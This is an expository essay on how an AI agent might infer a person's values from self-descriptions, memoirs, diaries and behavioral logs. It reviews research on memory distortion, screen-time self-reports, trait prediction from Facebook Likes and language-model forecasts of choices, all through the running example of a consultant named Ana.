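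But they may have cared only about seeming fair. People can want a reputation for something without wanting the thing itself, and the reputation is usually easier to get. A stated ideal may also reflect what the audience expects, since a consultant with two children could hardly publish the opposite. Back's results were reassuring about honesty, but they also showed that profile owners' ideals were barely reflected in the impressions strangers formed. At least for personality, then, the profiles were poor evidence of what their owners wanted to become.

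Aspiring to something also means admitting that one isn't there yet. Uziel found that people high in self-deceptive enhancement described their actual and ideal selves in much the same way. Someone like that may write a glowing description of herself because she is satisfied, and she might be puzzled if an agent started changing her life to match it.

On balance, an idealized self-portrait is weak evidence of aspiration unless it includes something the audience didn't ask for or an admission that the author falls short. In her essay, Ana writes as though family already comes first. When she tells her sister "I have to stop saying yes to Saturdays", she admits that it doesn't. Despite the doubts about how she talks to her sister, that message is better evidence of what she would like to change.

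## How memory alters memoirs and life stories

Ana's essay could mislead her agent even if she had written it with no audience in mind. It is partly a memoir, since it describes her life before and after her second child. Suppose she writes, "I used to work every weekend, and then my son was born and everything changed." She might believe this and still be wrong, because she has to work out from memory what she used to be like.

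### Rebuilding the past

*The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System* (Conway and Pleydell-Pearce, 2000) describes memories of one's own life as "transitory mental constructions." On this model, Ana reconstructs the month before her son's birth rather than replaying it. She starts from general knowledge of that period, such as who her clients were, and adds whatever sights, sounds and feelings have survived from particular days. Her current goals affect which details she finds and how she fits them together.

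Conway, Singer and Tagini (2004), in *The Self and Autobiographical Memory*, explain why memory might work this way. People need an accurate record of what they have just done so that, for example, they don't keep going back to check whether they locked the front door. They also need a stable sense of who they are, which depends more on their memories fitting together than on each one being exact. Accuracy is most useful in the first day or so, and people soon lose most of the detail, perhaps much of it overnight. The memories they keep tend to relate to their goals. Over a period that may last two years, they connect these memories to broader knowledge about the stages of their lives. They can then easily recall events that support their present view of themselves, and may distort or block out events that undermine it.

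Memories have to match reality to some extent, because people also use them to track how their plans are going. Conway and colleagues therefore don't conclude that people make up their pasts.

### Inferring an earlier self from the present one

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their earlier attitudes and abilities in two steps. They start from how they are now, then consider whether they have reason to think they have changed. If they see no reason, they assume they were much the same. Otherwise, they adjust by the amount they believe they have changed, which may be far from the real amount.

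Suppose that on the earlier scale from 0 (work first) to 10 (family first), Ana is at 7 now and was at 6 before her son was born. If she thinks she has always been the same, she will infer that she used to be at 7. If she thinks his birth moved her four points toward family, she will infer 3. She may also partly remember the 6, and if that memory counts for half of her answer, she will say 6.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. So she could overestimate or underestimate how much she used to put family first, depending on how she thinks she has changed.

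People who change their minds can misremember their earlier views as closer to their new ones. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman studied high school students whose views on busing children to integrate schools they had already recorded. They put students who agreed about busing into small discussion groups, each with another student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued well for the opposite view. Many changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that their answers would be checked. Students who hadn't been in a discussion recalled theirs accurately. Among those who had, the original opponents of busing remembered being much more favorable than they were, and the original supporters remembered being, on the whole, against it.

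Gregory Markus asked people about issues such as legalizing marijuana and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982. Their memories of their 1973 attitudes were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973. Memories of behavior shift too. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* describes an experiment in which Ross and his colleagues used dental-hygiene information to influence students' views on brushing their teeth. Students who had learned that frequent brushing could do harm remembered having brushed less often.

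People who expect to have changed can make the opposite error, as Michael Conway and Ross showed in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). They had students rate their own study skills, then assigned some to a study-skills course and the rest to a waiting list. Afterwards, both groups tried to recall their first ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course hadn't raised grades, but the students who took it had worked hard to improve, and remembering their earlier skills as worse let them believe they had.

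The students who took the study-skills course may have learned what good study skills are and realized how few they had started with. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* argues for asking people to look back for this reason, since beginners are bad at judging an ability they don't yet understand. People can also revise their ratings upwards. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* describes 335 people who took technical courses and then revised their ratings of their earlier competence in 23 of 35 areas, raising them in 22. But a change of standards can't fully explain the results of the study-skills experiment, because six months later the students who took the course also remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

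In a study of couples by Elaine Scharfe and Kim Bartholomew, people's memories of how they had related to their partners reflected the present about as much as the past. Participants described how they related to their partners, then eight months later described it again and recalled their original answers. Among women, the original answers accounted for 34 percent of the variation in what they recalled, and their current answers for a further 24 percent. Among men, the figures were 23 and 32 percent.

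### Flattering and unflattering memories

Grades are a convenient test of memory because schools keep records of them. In 1996 Harry Bahrick, Lynda Hall and Stephanie Berger asked 99 college students to recall their high school grades, 3,220 in all. The students correctly recalled about 89 percent of their As but only 29 percent of their Ds. When they were wrong, they usually remembered a higher grade than they had received.

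Remembering a grade as higher than it was need not be vanity. A student who mostly got As and has forgotten a D would guess too high just by going by her usual results. Bahrick and his colleagues concluded that students forgot a grade for ordinary reasons and then filled the gap with something pleasing. If that holds for memoirs, an author's wishes most influence the parts she remembers least well.

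People often judge themselves more harshly when they look further back. Anne Wilson and Michael Ross argue in *From chump to champ* (2001) that this is flattery too, because a person who criticizes her earlier self looks better now by comparison. In their six studies, people criticized their distant past selves more than their present ones, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement. They also thought they had improved more than their siblings and acquaintances had over the same period. The tendency was stronger for attributes that mattered more to them. This would be useful to Ana's agent because it suggests that Ana will be hardest on her younger self about the things she cares about most.

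However, *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach, 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't involve vanity. Good qualities are more common than bad ones and more alike. If Ana asks herself how she differs from her 25-year-old self, most of her good qualities won't come up because she still has them, so she is likely to think of a flaw. The results of six experiments with 1,796 people fit this account and showed no sign that people were trying to flatter themselves.

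Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) did find signs of a motive. People who remembered doing something immoral felt they had changed more since then than people who remembered doing something good, but this difference didn't appear when they remembered other people's actions. A general difference between good and bad qualities would not easily explain why the effect was limited to people's own actions. The question is still open, and an agent shouldn't assume that harsh words about a younger self reveal what matters most to the author.

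### John Dean and the White House tapes

Participants in these experiments mostly gave ratings, whereas a memoir describes scenes, so the Watergate scandal offers a better comparison. In June 1973 John Dean, former counsel to President Richard Nixon, testified to a Senate committee about the White House's attempt to cover up its part in a burglary. His 245-page statement described dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he had prepared it by going through newspaper clippings and trying to recall what he was doing when each story appeared. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder." Soon after his testimony, the committee learned that Nixon had been secretly taping his conversations in the Oval Office.

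*John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two of these conversations. The first took place on September 15, 1972, just after a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Dean's job had been to keep the investigation away from the White House, and he went to the Oval Office expecting praise.

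Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down and said that Robert Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept Nixon posted on Dean's work. In Dean's account, Nixon then praised the work and said he was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he replied that he couldn't take the credit and warned that the matter might some day unravel. The transcript of the meeting's opening contains none of this. Later in the meeting, Dean predicted the opposite, that nothing would "come crashing down" before the election. Neisser points out that Dean had forgotten the gist of what people said as well as their words.

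Nixon did praise Dean later in the conversation, for "putting your fingers in the leaks," but Dean didn't remember this striking phrase. He also remembered Nixon bringing up J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, though it was Dean who had done so. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for exact words, Dean admitted he couldn't recall some of them but insisted he had told Nixon the matter was "contained," a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks this questioning may have made Dean more believable. When Baker asked about the start of the meeting, Dean began by referring to his written statement, so by then he may have been remembering the statement instead of the meeting.

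Dean remembered his meeting with Nixon on March 21, 1973, much better. He had asked to see Nixon alone to tell him how serious things had become, and he spent about an hour delivering a report he had prepared. He later recalled the gist of it accurately. He correctly remembered telling Nixon that there was a cancer growing on the presidency, but he added a warning he hadn't given, that it would kill the president himself. Haldeman then joined them for another 45 minutes, which Dean barely mentioned in his testimony.

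On March 21, Nixon said several times that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered this, but he placed it on March 13 and added a vivid picture of Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman. The transcript for March 13 contains no such remarks. Neisser suggests that Dean thought of March 21 as the day of his own big speech and so moved everything else to another day.

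Yet Dean was right about what mattered to the committee. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew of it and approved, and the senior officials Dean named went to prison for what he said they had done. Neisser calls memories like these "repisodic", meaning that what feels like the memory of one episode stands for a series of similar ones. Dean remembered what Nixon said often and what he himself had rehearsed. Markostamou (2026) notes in *Unique and Repeated Events in Autobiographical Memory* that psychologists have mostly studied memories of unique events and still know very little about memories of repeated ones.

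Dean was one ambitious man under great pressure, and Neisser guesses that he reconstructed more than most people would. The case still seems encouraging for learning about values from memoirs, because a value shows up across many situations and Dean got that kind of pattern right, except, Neisser says, where it affected the importance of his own role. That exception matters because an author's own role is the main subject of a memoir. Dean's testimony is good evidence of what Nixon wanted in September 1972 but much worse evidence of what Dean wanted, because it portrays him as a worried man giving warnings when he was in fact celebrating.

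### From memories to a memoir

The psychologist Dan McAdams has argued since the 1980s that adults make sense of their lives by making them into a story with chapters, turning points and themes, and that this story is a large part of their identity. Conway and colleagues explain that people learn from their culture which events a normal life contains and in what order, and that they borrow familiar plots, such as recovery from addiction, for their own stories.

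McAdams studied redemption stories, in which something bad leads to something good. For example, a man might say that losing his job brought him closer to his children. McAdams found that American adults who cared most about helping the next generation tended to tell more of these stories. So the plots people choose are somewhat connected to their values, but the job loss may not have had the effect the man describes.

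When people retell their life stories, the scenes they choose change more than the way they tell them. In a 2006 study, McAdams and his colleagues asked students to describe ten important scenes from their lives, then asked again three months and three years later. Only 28 percent of the original scenes came up again after three months, and 22 percent after three years, but the emotional tone and complexity of the stories changed less. If Ana leaves something out of one account of her life, her agent should treat the omission as weak evidence of what she values.

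A memoirist has to select even more severely. Ana works about 3,000 hours a year, and an essay has room for perhaps three scenes. She also has to connect them, and people who connect events sometimes add causes that weren't there. In an experiment by Rand Spiro, people read about Bob, who didn't want children, and his girlfriend Margie, who was horrified to hear it. Some readers then learned that the couple had married anyway. When these readers later recalled the story, they added events that would explain the marriage, such as an agreement to adopt. A memoirist who writes "Then my son was born and everything changed" could be adding an explanation in the same way.

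Publication adds the pressures of an audience and also affects the author's memory. Someone who has written a scene, gone over it with an editor and read it aloud at bookshops has rehearsed it as thoroughly as Dean rehearsed his report. The book may even change what she values. *The identity function of autobiographical memory* (2003) reviews evidence that people's memories and their present view of themselves shape each other.

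### What a diary adds

A diarist writes while she still remembers the details of the day and before she knows how things will turn out, so a diary can record feelings that a later memoir might understate. Linda Levine asked people who supported Ross Perot for president in 1992 to describe their feelings in July, when he withdrew from the race, and to recall them after the November election, by which time he had rejoined it and lost. Their memories were accurate in many ways, but supporters who had deserted him remembered having been less sad and less hopeful than they had said they were, and those who had left and come back remembered less anger.

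Even diarists may not notice what they have forgotten. Craig Barclay and Henry Wellman had people record everyday events and later showed them altered versions of their entries. The participants accepted many of the altered versions as their own.

Keeping a diary does more to prevent distortion from hindsight than from vanity. If Dean had written an entry on the evening of September 15, he could hardly have included a warning that the cover-up might unravel, because he didn't yet think so. He might still have exaggerated Nixon's praise.

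A diary is worse than a memoir at showing which feelings last. An entry like "I hate this job," written at midnight after a canceled flight, may accurately record a mood that was gone by the next morning. A memoirist has had years to find out which of her moods kept coming back. An agent with access to both should therefore look for complaints and hopes that recur in the diary over months, then check whether the memoir gives them the same importance.

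### Reading values from the mistakes

These distortions may not matter to an agent that only wants to know what its principal values today, because if Ana's present aims distort her memories, the direction of the distortion is evidence of those aims. Dean's case supports this. His errors mostly credited him with more praise than he had received or more foresight than he had shown, and by June 1973 he had good reason to wish for both.

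But some distortions have nothing to do with a person's own aims. Spiro's readers, for example, had no stake in whether Bob and Margie married. Other distortions are too common to be informative. If almost everyone remembers their grades as better than they were, an agent that notices Ana doing this learns little about how she differs from other people.

Ross's theory raises a more serious problem, because people with opposite values can make the same memory mistake. Suppose Ana misremembers how many weekends she worked before her son was born.

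| What she puts first now | Does she think she has changed? | Weekends she remembers working |
|---|---|---|
| Family | No | Too few |
| Family | Yes, she used to put work first | Too many |
| Work | No | Too many |
| Work | Yes, she used to put family first | Too few |

If a woman remembers working more hours in the past than she did, she may be a devoted mother who feels she has reformed, or an ambitious consultant who is proud of always having worked hard. An agent inferring her values can tell these apart only if it knows whether she thinks she has changed. It also needs a record from the time to tell whether her memory is distorted.

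Ana's essay meets both conditions. She writes that she used to work every weekend and that everything changed. Suppose her old calendar shows that she worked about one weekend in three. She has then exaggerated how much she used to work in a way that makes her seem reformed, which suggests that when she wrote the essay she wanted to have left weekend work behind. This is a reason to decline the client, but it isn't evidence that she has cut back, and her eight recent acceptances indicate that she hasn't. Like the students on the study-skills course, she may believe she has improved because she remembers her starting point as worse than it was.

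Ana's agent should check her claims about what she did against the calendar and ignore any that it contradicts. It should keep her judgments of what she did, such as whether she sounds proud or sorry about those weekends, as evidence of her aims on the date she wrote them. If she publishes a memoir at 60 that describes this year, the book will mostly be evidence about her at 60. Her diary, if she keeps one, would be better evidence of what she cares about now.

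## What behavioral logs record and what they miss

Checking Ana's essay against her old calendar makes sense only if the calendar is the better record of what she did. An automatic log is usually better than memory for simple facts, such as how often she did something and for how long. Researchers have studied this most closely for device use, which devices record automatically.

### Reported and logged screen time

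In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) gathered studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs of it. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the correlation between reports and logs was 0.38, so reports accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in logged use. In another 49 comparisons, the average report came within 5 percent of the average log only three times. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so an agent can't apply a standard correction. Because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate in these averages, they don't show how many individuals reported their use accurately.

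Screen time is unusually hard to report accurately. People pick up their phones for a few seconds at a time, often while doing something else, and they have the most trouble recalling things they do often and without much thought. Ana could count last year's Saturday flights much more accurately than the minutes she spent on email.

Self-reports can be inaccurate even when people are asked soon after the behavior. Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, asked 159 adolescents six times a day for three weeks how long they had spent on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour, while software on their phones logged their use. Adolescents who reported more use than others also tended to have more logged use (a correlation of 0.44). When an adolescent reported more use than usual, the phone also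 tended to log more than usual, but this correlation was only 0.30. On average, the adolescents reported 14 minutes of use per hour, while their phones logged six.

Even so, the reports predicted the adolescents' self-esteem, well-being and closeness to friends about as well as the logs did, though neither predicted them well. The adolescents also rated their own well-being, and someone who judges herself harshly might both overstate her time online and understate her happiness. But an accurate record of minutes revealed little about how the adolescents felt, and an agent trying to learn what people value has a similar problem.

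Some recent studies have found better agreement between self-reports and logs. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that 495 American adolescents' reports of their social media use correlated at 0.64 with phone logs when both covered the same three weeks, and at 0.50 when the adolescents described the past year. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* (Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues, 2026) asked 103 TikTok users how often they used the app, on a scale from "never" to "constantly," and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.65 between their answers and four logged measures. But participants gave the same answer for very different amounts of use. Two answered "sometimes," although TikTok had delivered 99 videos to one of them in the past month and 19,526 to the other. If Ana writes that she sometimes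 works weekends, her agent should look up how many she has worked.

### From Likes to traits

Inferring a trait from a record of behavior requires a model of how the two are related. Researchers usually build one from data on people whose traits they think they already know. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) builds such a model from Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, product or musician.

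The researchers began with a table that had a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 things they could like. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 otherwise. Because 55,814 columns were too many to model sensibly, the researchers compressed the table into 100 components, which are patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. They then used regression to weight these components so that they best reproduced the volunteers' scores on a personality questionnaire, and tested the weights on volunteers they had left out.

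The predicted scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and lower values for the other traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. Some of the useful Likes were obvious, but others weren't, such as the Like for curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

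Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou et al., 2015) compared such a model with people's friends in a study of 86,220 volunteers. The model's judgments correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaires, while their Facebook friends' judgments correlated at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of predictions from social media that found lower correlations, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

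The best-known results concern personality, although *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) extends the idea to values. It's also debatable whether Likes count as behavior in the relevant sense. Facebook made them public by default when Kosinski and colleagues did their study, so clicking "Like" was closer to wearing a badge than to buying something. Some of the patterns the model used probably reflected self-presentation.

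### Language models reading raw logs

Koo and colleagues point out that a language model can interpret a mixture of everyday traces without any training examples of people whose traits are known. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, inferred traits from Facebook posts this way. Their estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.29 to 0.33, not far below what purpose-built models achieved.

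Language models can also produce descriptions instead of scores. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads screenshots or emails and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence level. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might state with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with 0.4 confidence that he needs to buy or rent a suit. It revises the statements as it gets more evidence. Eighteen people rated the statements it had drawn from their email 76 percent accurate on average, and 100 percent accurate where the system was most confident.

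Logs mix lasting interests with passing errands. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to separate them. It groups each day's searches and clicks by apparent purpose, sorts the groups into several "personas" for each user, and links each persona to the records behind it. Ana might get personas as a consultant, a parent and a keen runner. She could then open the records behind the runner persona and explain that she had been shopping for her brother's birthday.

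When a log doesn't settle a question, a language model may fill the gap with a stereotype. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had a language model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. It did well overall on country and gender, but it mistook half of the women for men, largely because it treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male. It also didn't guess the right age bracket for anyone aged 45 or over. A model reading Ana's logs could assign her the priorities of a typical consultant, and nobody would notice the mistake because the same guess would often be right about other consultants.

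Different logs also reveal different things about a person. Zaman and Garimella had search and video histories as well as ChatGPT conversations for 212 of the Indian participants. Searches revealed more about religion and income, and the ChatGPT conversations more about age, education and voting.

### Checking the model against a self-report

Almost all of these accuracy figures come from comparing a model's output with what people said about themselves. The "actual" personality in Kosinski and colleagues' study was a score on a 20-item questionnaire, and the people who rated Shaikh and colleagues' system were judging statements about themselves. This is a problem for anyone who turns to traces because they distrust self-description, since the model is trained to reproduce it. Suppose people who like inspirational quotes about family also tend to overrate their devotion to their own families.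 The model will learn to overrate the devotion of everyone who likes such quotes, and these errors will be counted as correct because they match what people said about themselves.

Random error in the questionnaire is less of a problem, because researchers can estimate its effect. When people retook the openness questionnaire, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.50. If the errors are random and unrelated, a single questionnaire score correlates with the stable trait at √0.50, or 0.71. Predictions from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43, so their correlation with the trait is 0.43/0.71, or 0.61. Likes were therefore nearly as informative about openness as the questionnaire was. Calculations like this can't remove a bias that the model learned from the questionnaire.

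One way to avoid this problem is to test the model against something other than the questionnaire. Youyou and colleagues compared the model's judgments with life outcomes such as substance use and physical health, and the judgments predicted some outcomes better than people's ratings of their own personality did. That is more convincing, though outcomes often come from surveys too, as substance use did in Kosinski and colleagues' data.

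Choi and colleagues tested whether their personas predicted what users searched for and clicked on the following week. This avoids self-report, but it tests only prediction, so a model can pass by predicting that someone will read celebrity gossip, even if she wishes she didn't.

### What never reaches the log

A better model can't make up for everything missing from the data, such as the options a person had. Ana's grocery orders contain no fresh fish, but the only delivery service in her area doesn't sell any.

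Money and duties limit choices in the same way. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43, as high as Kosinski and colleagues' figure for openness. What people like online therefore correlates with what they earn, and a model meant to measure one can easily measure the other instead. If Ana's brother always books the cheapest flight, he may value thrift or he may be short of money. If he drives their father to dialysis three evenings a week, the lack of choir practice in his calendar is no evidence that he doesn't care about singing.

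Many log entries reflect a default that someone else set, or a decision the person made long ago. Ana's meetings last exactly an hour because her calendar software suggests an hour. Her monthly donation to an animal shelter continues because she signed up six years ago and never canceled. Logging software can even record activity when the person isn't doing anything. Parry and colleagues warn that it may count an app running in the background as one in use.

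Sometimes the logged activity is another person's. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 4 percent of the adolescents who answered a follow-up survey said that someone else had used their phone at least a quarter of the time. Sharing must be far more common on a family's streaming account, such as Ana's, where the history is mostly cartoons.

Logs also miss activity that happens where nothing is recording, such as Ana reading to her children every night she is home. The phones in Zhao and colleagues' study logged about half an hour of gaming a day, while the adolescents reported two and a half hours. They weren't necessarily exaggerating, since by their own account only a third of their gaming took place on phones. In an early study by Reynol Junco, described in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, college students said they spent 145 minutes a day on Facebook and the software logged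 26, but it ran only on their computers. When a logged amount differs from what a person reports, the agent should check what the log covers before deciding that the person is wrong.

A rare choice may be in the log and still have almost no effect on the result. Suppose Ana once sent an email turning down a much better job because it would have meant misleading clients. That email is better evidence of how she ranks honesty than thousands of her searches. But a statistical model learns from what many people have in common. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labeled as gay in Kosinski and colleagues' data had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on popular Likes that were each only slightly informative. It would have learned nothing from a choice that one person made once. A language model could at least recognize that Ana's refusal mattered, if it read that email.

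Restraint is even harder to see in a log. Ana has access to her colleagues' salary files and has never opened them. Her log is the same as that of someone who doesn't know the files exist. To show that she resisted temptation, it would need to record that she was tempted.

### What people click and what they see

People can click only on what they are shown, and on most platforms someone else chooses what that is. Suppose a news app shows Ana 90 articles about business and 10 about parenting, and she opens 10 percent of the business articles and 50 percent of the parenting ones. Her log will contain nine clicks on business and five on parenting, which makes her look more interested in business. But she was five times as likely to open a parenting article when she saw one. An agent could work out these rates if the log included the articles she passed over, but many logs don't.

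Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared what readers of a mobile news app said they wanted with what they opened over six months. For 77 percent of 698 readers, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. Even random matching would have produced 55 to 62 percent, depending on the calculation, because one category drew 69 percent of all clicks and was an easy guess for almost anyone.

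Park also compared each reader's full set of stated interests with their three most-clicked categories, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a reader says she likes politics, science, culture and business but mostly opens articles on politics, crime and the weather, one category is on both lists and six are on at least one, so the overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 by chance.

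The measure includes at most three clicked categories, so someone who listed six interests couldn't score above 0.5 even if she clicked only on those six. Many readers had also clicked only a few times. The low average therefore doesn't mean that readers were wrong about more than three-quarters of their interests. Among those with at least ten clicks, the average rose to 0.31, though most of the categories on the two lists didn't match even among these readers. People's stated interests seem to be a reasonably good guide to their main interest and a much weaker guide to the rest of what they read.

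Exposure probably explains part of the difference. About 65 percent of clicks came from the app's headline sections, which direct everyone's attention to the day's big stories. The categories readers clicked on had more weight in their profiles when the clicks came from category pages than when they came from headlines. We would expect this if people who look for a topic follow their own interests, while people who browse headlines partly follow an editor's. But readers chose their own route, so the stories or the readers may have differed in other ways.

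The app's record of its personalized recommendations did little to explain clicks. Of the clicks Park could check, 11 percent were on articles recommended to the reader that day, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. The log also couldn't show whether a reader had seen a recommendation or had read an article after opening it. For Ana's agent, a search she typed is therefore better evidence of her interests than a headline she tapped.

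### Performing for the log

Behavioral traces have an advantage over an essay as evidence because people usually leave them without thinking of an audience. Once people know they are being logged, they may start to behave with the log in mind, as Shetlanders did when they realized the neighbors could see them through the window.

The evidence that tracking changes volunteers' behavior is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 79 percent of those who answered the follow-up survey said that being tracked hadn't changed their screen use. In *Passive Sensing of Preteens’ Smartphone Use*, most of the children said their phone use had changed "a lot," but the same article cites another study in which tracked children used their phones only about 11 minutes more per day. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* found little systematic change in physical activity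 over the course of a study, even though participants wore a sensor and repeatedly answered questions about their activity. The study had no unmonitored group, so participants may have become more active on the first day and stayed that way.

People may react more to who will see the data than to being measured. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* points out that most studies can't separate a person's reaction to wearing a device from their reaction to knowing that a researcher will look at the results. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, people with sensors in their homes knew that the research team might judge what they did, and some changed their behavior, in a few cases markedly when a video camera was running. Some tracking software also lets people pause it or exclude certain websites, as *When survey science met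 web tracking* notes, so a log may show no visits to a gambling site only because the person excluded that site.

Participants in these studies generally had little to gain from a good record, but users of recommendation systems have something to gain because what they click affects what they see next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that people changed their behavior when they believed it would get them better recommendations. Asked about the platforms they normally use, about 47 percent of participants clearly described doing this, 28 percent said they didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. Some wanted to give the algorithm more accurate information about themselves, and others wanted to hide things from it.

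Someone who chooses her clicks to shape what an app recommends may leave better evidence of what she endorses than she would by clicking naturally. If Ana skips a celebrity story she'd love to read because she doesn't want the app to show her more of them, the skip is close to an instruction. But an agent that treats it as evidence of her tastes will wrongly infer that celebrity stories bore her.

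The risk is greater when people expect someone to judge them by the log. If Ana learns that her agent infers her priorities from her calendar, the calendar can become self-presentation, like the essay. She can fill her Saturdays with blocks marked "family" in under a minute and still fly to the client.

Traces are harder to fake when leaving them requires a sacrifice. Ana can create a location record of Saturdays at home only by staying home or going out without her phone. If she stays, her children have her company whatever her reason. The record still wouldn't show her agent whether she would stay home if nobody were checking, but it would show that she had given up the trip.

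## Which source better predicts a person's answers and choices

Ana's essay and her calendar can each mislead her agent, but it isn't yet clear which would do so more often. A direct test would give one agent a person's words and another the same person's past choices, then compare how well each predicts what the person does next. Researchers have recently run a few similar tests, mostly with language models as the agents. These tests measure how well an agent predicts a person's choices, not how well it makes choices for them.

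### Lotteries and written instructions

The cleanest test is in Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026). American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. They had a reason to write carefully, because their bonus might depend on a choice the AI made. Participants then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI. Ellis and Huang excluded people who wrote useless instructions or pasted in text, which left 267.

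For each person, researchers set up two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The copy given the 13 earlier choices matched 74 percent of the later ones, or about 9.6 out of 13. The copy given the instructions matched 71 percent (about 9.2), and a copy given no information about the person matched 65 percent (about 8.5). Past choices predicted better, but by less than half a choice per person, and the model would have made most of its correct predictions without either source.

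Two past choices predicted as accurately as the instructions if they came from the right kind of question. Two choices on hard questions were enough, as were two on questions designed to reveal an inconsistency in people's choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Two choices on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, raised accuracy only to 68 percent, presumably because most people answer those questions alike.

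For example, someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard theory her preference shouldn't flip. For participants who never flipped in this way, instructions were about as accurate as choices. With each additional flip, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that complicated preferences are harder to put into words. If Ana's willingness to travel depends on the client, the season and how the last trip went, she may also find it easier to choose than to explain how she chooses.

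The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters, or two or three sentences. When Claude wrote instructions from each person's 13 choices, a copy of the model that read them matched 73 percent of the later choices, statistically no different from the result when a copy saw the choices themselves. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to articulate their preferences. That is plausible, but the participants may not have known what their preferences were. Claude's instructions summarized behavior, so they show that the information can be put into words, not that the participants had it. Someone who has never noticed that she avoids small chances of winning nothing can't put that in her instructions, however well she writes.

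Participants also had to decide whether to give an AI their choices or their instructions. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the source that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than chance. With only 13 questions per person, luck often determined which source did better, so nobody could have picked the better one every time. Still, asking Ana whether to go by her essay or her calendar probably wouldn't improve her agent's forecasts.

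The prediction also depends on which AI makes it. The two sources predicted different lotteries about a quarter of the time. In those cases, a copy of Claude that saw both made the same prediction as the instructions 67 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two assistants with access to the same folder could therefore give Ana's client different answers because they run on different models.

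Ellis and Huang studied a subject on which people have little reason to flatter themselves, and they note that words and choices may differ more when social approval or temptation is involved. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how well an essay on motherhood predicts its writer's answers and choices.

### The commonest answer as a baseline

The 65 percent in the lottery experiment is a baseline, the score an agent can reach without knowing anything about the individual. A forecaster can seem well informed to anyone who doesn't compare its score with the baseline. Suppose 85 percent of the consultants at Ana's firm accept any given Saturday request. An agent that predicts "accept" for everyone will be right 85 percent of the time. If another agent reads all their essays and scores 84 percent, the essays haven't helped it.

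*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of self-description against such a baseline. In the study, 1,052 American adults talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life stories and their views on issues such as race. They also wrote a short paragraph about themselves and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they answered the survey questions again.

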